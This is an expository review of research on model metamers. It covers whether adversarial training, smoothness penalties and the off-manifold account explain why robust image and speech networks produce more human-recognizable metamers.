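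Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found aligned gradients in a network without adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of an image:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+u)]$$

They also trained the network on noisy images. When they followed the averaged gradients, the pictures took on features of the target label but often didn't form a coherent whole. For example, a synthesized solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

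The noise was large. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 194. Feather and colleagues used much smaller random perturbations as a control for their image networks, about 65 times smaller for an L2 limit of 3. The control's failure to improve metamers therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from larger random noise.

Perceptually aligned gradients don't require much robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in networks trained on very small adversarial perturbations. These networks were not highly robust, but they were about as accurate as standard networks.

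Ganz and colleagues tested the reverse connection, whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust. They trained classifiers to give the right label and to have gradients that pointed in a meaningful direction, such as toward another image with the target label. The classifiers never saw a perturbed image during training, yet they became much more robust than standard ones. This makes it less likely that aligned gradients are just a side effect of training on adversarial perturbations.

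The search for a metamer also follows gradients back to the input, so networks with aligned gradients might have recognizable metamers. But the usual demonstrations of aligned gradients start from a photograph or a blurry average of photographs, while the metamer search starts from noise, where the gradients may not be meaningful.

### More recognizable image metamers

Feather and colleagues tested metamers from five adversarially trained image networks, three with the ResNet50 architecture and two with AlexNet. Viewers saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise to interrupt further processing. They then clicked one of 16 icons. Twenty people took part for each architecture.

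All five networks had more recognizable metamers than the standard network with the same architecture. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not produce this benefit. The table compares these results with those for speech. Each partial η² value is the approximate lower bound for its group.

| Result | Images | Speech, altered waveforms | Speech, altered cochleagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
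| Networks that improved on standard training | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Partial η² for the networks that improved | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Partial η² for the advantage over random perturbations | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

Adversarial training helped in both vision and hearing, except in the one speech network that showed no overall gain. But people still could not fully recognize late-stage metamers from any of the adversarially trained networks, whether for images or speech.

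The kind of perturbation may matter more for speech than for vision. In a pilot experiment with ten viewers, Feather and colleagues compared two adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, one with an L∞ limit and one with an L2 limit. The difference between them varied only slightly with the stage (partial η² = 0.10, versus 0.37 in the CochResNet50 pilot). Both pilots were small, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

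### Why the sizes of the gains are hard to compare

The gains in recognition may have differed in size even though the partial η² values for images and cochleagrams are similar. Partial η² depends on how much people vary, and the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Five of the 16 image categories are animals, so a viewer who can tell only that a picture shows an animal will choose the right category 20% of the time, while a listener would have to narrow 793 words down to five to do as well.

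The perturbation limits are not comparable either. Suppose the pixel values of a photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 is then 37 dB weaker than the image, or 30 dB weaker if the image is measured after subtracting the mean pixel value. The largest L2 perturbation of the speech waveforms was 26 dB weaker than the clip. Even if these numbers matched, people might not find the two perturbations equally noticeable.

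The standard speech networks also learned from words mixed with background sounds, while the standard image networks learned mostly from ordinary photographs. In addition, the speech networks start with a fixed simulation of the ear, and the standard image networks have no such stage. Either difference could change how much adversarial training can improve the metamers.

Small changes to sound may also be easier to notice than small changes to an image. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes attacks designed to hide a perturbation beneath louder parts of the speech. When the attacks were also designed to work under simulated room acoustics, people reported noise in 83% of the altered clips, compared with 6% of the clean ones. This shows that a perturbation can be audible even when it is designed to be hidden, but not how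 audible the perturbations in the metamer study were, because these attacks were designed to produce a chosen transcription.

If listeners can hear the perturbations used in training, a network might learn to ignore cues that people need, which could be one reason for the weaker waveform results.

### How general the benefit is

The benefit of robustness extends to speech, where eight of the nine adversarially trained networks improved on standard ones. For both images and speech, other networks also recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often than those of standard networks. The proposed explanation, that robust networks combine more cues, is not specific to images.

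It is much less certain that the benefit extends to speech networks in general. The evidence comes from one research group, which tested two convolutional architectures on a single task and trained only one network for each combination of architecture and perturbation.

Taken alone, the waveform results suggest that the benefit of robustness in hearing is real but unreliable. Four gains out of five are hard to attribute to chance, and a waveform is the most direct counterpart of an image's pixels. But the weakest of these gains was much less consistent across people than any of the gains in vision, and one network gained nothing.

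Cochleagram training gives the strongest evidence that hearing can benefit as consistently as vision. However, it perturbs the cochleagram, a representation designed to imitate the human ear, so the choice of representation may contribute to the result. The cochleagram alone cannot explain the gain, because the standard networks and the random controls used the same one, but it might still be necessary for such a large gain. The image experiments included no comparable training on perturbations inside a network, so they cannot show whether this approach would also help vision.

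The evidence for vision is broader. A separate study, *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021), compares image networks using inputs that a network represents identically (essentially metamers). Networks with residual connections tended to have the most human-like invariances when trained without labels and with adversarial perturbations.

Architecture still matters in vision. Images matched to several robust transformers looked natural but were hard for other networks to classify. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* suggests that transformers preserve an image's overall texture but may miss details that other networks need. The paper does not test this explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that large speech transformers would benefit from robustness as CochResNet50 and CochCNN9 did.

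Earlier work on adversarial training for sound can't fill this gap. Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, trained six architectures to recognize environmental sounds such as sirens and barking dogs. They altered pictures of the sounds' frequencies over time, much as cochleagram training does. Adversarial training lowered recognition accuracy by about 7 to 29 percentage points, depending on the network and the input, but attackers needed perturbations about 1.4 to 2.9 times as large to fool the networks reliably. The study shows that adversarial training can make other sound networks more robust, but it can't show whether the training makes them more human-like because it didn't test human listeners.

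Adversarial training can also reduce invariance when networks are not evaluated by human recognition. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* scored networks by comparing the features of each metamer with those of the original graph and checking whether the labels matched. It tested adversarial training, residual connections and a different activation function on six architectures. All three reduced excessive invariance, adversarial training most consistently. This suggests that the effect on invariance is not limited to perception, but it does not show whether the remaining invariances resemble human ones.

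### Smoother metamers

Metamers from standard image networks contain a lot of fine noise, while those from adversarially trained networks look smoother. Perhaps adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable only by removing this noise. If so, adding a preference for smooth images to the metamer search should make a standard network's metamers just as recognizable.

Feather and colleagues tested this with a standard AlexNet. They added two penalties to the search, one for extreme pixel values and one for differences between neighboring pixels. The smoothness penalty, called total variation, is

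$$R_{\mathrm{TV}}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right],$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. A row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has one jump and adds 1 to the penalty. A row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps and adds 3. The penalty therefore discourages fine noise more than a single clean edge.

Twenty people viewed the resulting images. The penalties made the standard network's metamers more recognizable (partial η² above 0.87), but an adversarially trained network's metamers were more recognizable still, even without the penalties (partial η² above 0.81). Smoothness therefore explains at most part of the benefit.

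Feather and colleagues gave the penalties a good chance to work. They adjusted the smoothness penalty's strength for each stage and chose the other penalty's strength partly by looking for the most recognizable images. They also tried much larger search steps because the usual steps left the images too gray.

However, the penalties pulled the search away from the reference's activations, so the matches tended to be worse. At one early stage, only 2 of 400 images met the criteria for a match with the strongest smoothness penalty, and Feather and colleagues used a weaker penalty for that stage in the viewing test. Because the penalties changed both how the images looked and how well they matched, the experiment can't isolate the effect of smoothness.

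Penalties can also make metamers look worse. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* presents one that made any network appear to share very few invariances with people. The paper recommends comparing networks without penalties, since a penalty can change the apparent result even when the network is the same.

Feather and colleagues did not repeat the smoothness experiment with speech, noting that the right penalty for sound isn't obvious. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, but speech contains rapid changes that listeners need. At 20,000 samples per second, a penalty on squared differences between neighboring samples would be about 350 times as large for a 4,000 Hz tone as for an equally strong 200 Hz tone, so the search would tend to remove the high-frequency hiss that helps people recognize "s". A penalty on differences within the cochleagram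 might work better, but it could still blur the sudden onset of a "t".

### The off-manifold explanation

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation of why robust networks have meaningful gradients. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the paper treats them as lying on a manifold, which here means a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface turns one natural image into another, for example by changing the shape of a dog's ear, while moving off it adds patterns that natural images don't contain, such as static.

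A gradient can be split into a part that lies along the manifold and a part that points away from it. If $u$ is very small random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is its off-manifold part, a network's score $f$ satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \approx \frac{\lVert \nabla f_{\text{off}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2}.$$

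A small change $u$ alters the score by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, so a network that barely responds to off-manifold noise must have a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. For example, if the gradient has a length of 3 along the manifold and 1 away from it, the off-manifold part accounts for $1^2/(3^2+1^2)$, or 10%, of its squared length. Following such a gradient changes the image in ways that natural images vary.

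Robust training discourages sensitivity to small changes without explicitly distinguishing changes along the manifold of natural images from changes off it. A classifier must respond to some changes along the manifold to tell a cat from a dog, but it can ignore off-manifold changes without losing accuracy on natural images. The easiest way to be both accurate and insensitive to small changes is therefore to reduce the off-manifold response first.

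To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained image networks with varying amounts of robustness, using adversarial training and other methods. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They also compared each classifier's gradients with those of a generative image model. They found three regimes:

| Robustness | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to changes along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
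|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | Strong | High | Poorly aligned |
| Intermediate | Weak | Strong | High | Well aligned |
| Excessive | Weak | Weak | Low | Poorly aligned |

The experiments support the account, especially because several training methods gave the same pattern. But the researchers measured alignment with another neural network's estimate of visual similarity, not with human judgments. They also acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that robust training must produce this pattern.

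If metamers follow the same pattern, their recognizability would rise with robustness and then fall. This could help explain why recognizability and robustness are only weakly correlated among adversarially trained image networks. It would also fit the results for CochResNet50, which improved with the smaller L2 limit on waveforms but not the larger one. CochCNN9 fits less well, since it improved with the larger limit.

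A larger problem is that the equation concerns small changes around a natural image, but the metamer search starts far from one. The off-manifold account is therefore a good explanation of meaningful gradients but only a possible explanation of recognizable metamers.

### Applying the explanation to sound

No one appears to have tested the off-manifold account with speech networks. The first difficulty is defining the manifold of natural sounds. Adding rain to speech gives an ordinary sound, whereas adding one photograph to another rarely gives a natural photograph. Speech mixed with many kinds of noise therefore lies on the manifold, and the speech networks' training data included such mixtures.

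Srinivas and colleagues address a similar problem in vision by separating the signal, which helps to determine the label, from distractors such as the background. They argue that meaningful gradients follow the signal, not everything that occurs in natural images. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. Relative to noise on the digit, noise on the letter affected a robust network much less than a standard one. In speech, the word would be the signal and the rain a distractor, but the two overlap in the waveform, so they are harder to separate than a digit and a letter.

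The account might seem to explain why cochleagram training works so well. This training includes patterns that no sound could produce, and a network that learns to ignore them becomes less sensitive to off-manifold changes. But the metamer search adjusts the waveform, so it never creates such patterns. If $J$ describes how small changes to the waveform alter the cochleagram, and $g$ is the gradient at the cochleagram, the search uses

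$$\nabla_{\text{waveform}} = J^{\top} g.$$

Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ removes any part of $g$ that is perpendicular to all the changes a waveform could cause, so learning to ignore only that part would not alter the search. For the off-manifold account to explain the better metamers, cochleagram training must also reduce the network's response to patterns that sounds can produce but speech rarely contains.

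Researchers could check this by training an autoencoder on clean speech and using it to estimate which small changes to a recording keep it speech-like and which make it less so. They could then measure how strongly the standard, waveform-trained and cochleagram-trained networks respond to each kind of change. If the account is right, the networks with the most recognizable metamers should respond least to changes that make a recording less speech-like, relative to their response to the other kind. Repeating the measurements on partly finished metamers would show whether the pattern holds far from natural speech, where most of the search takes place.
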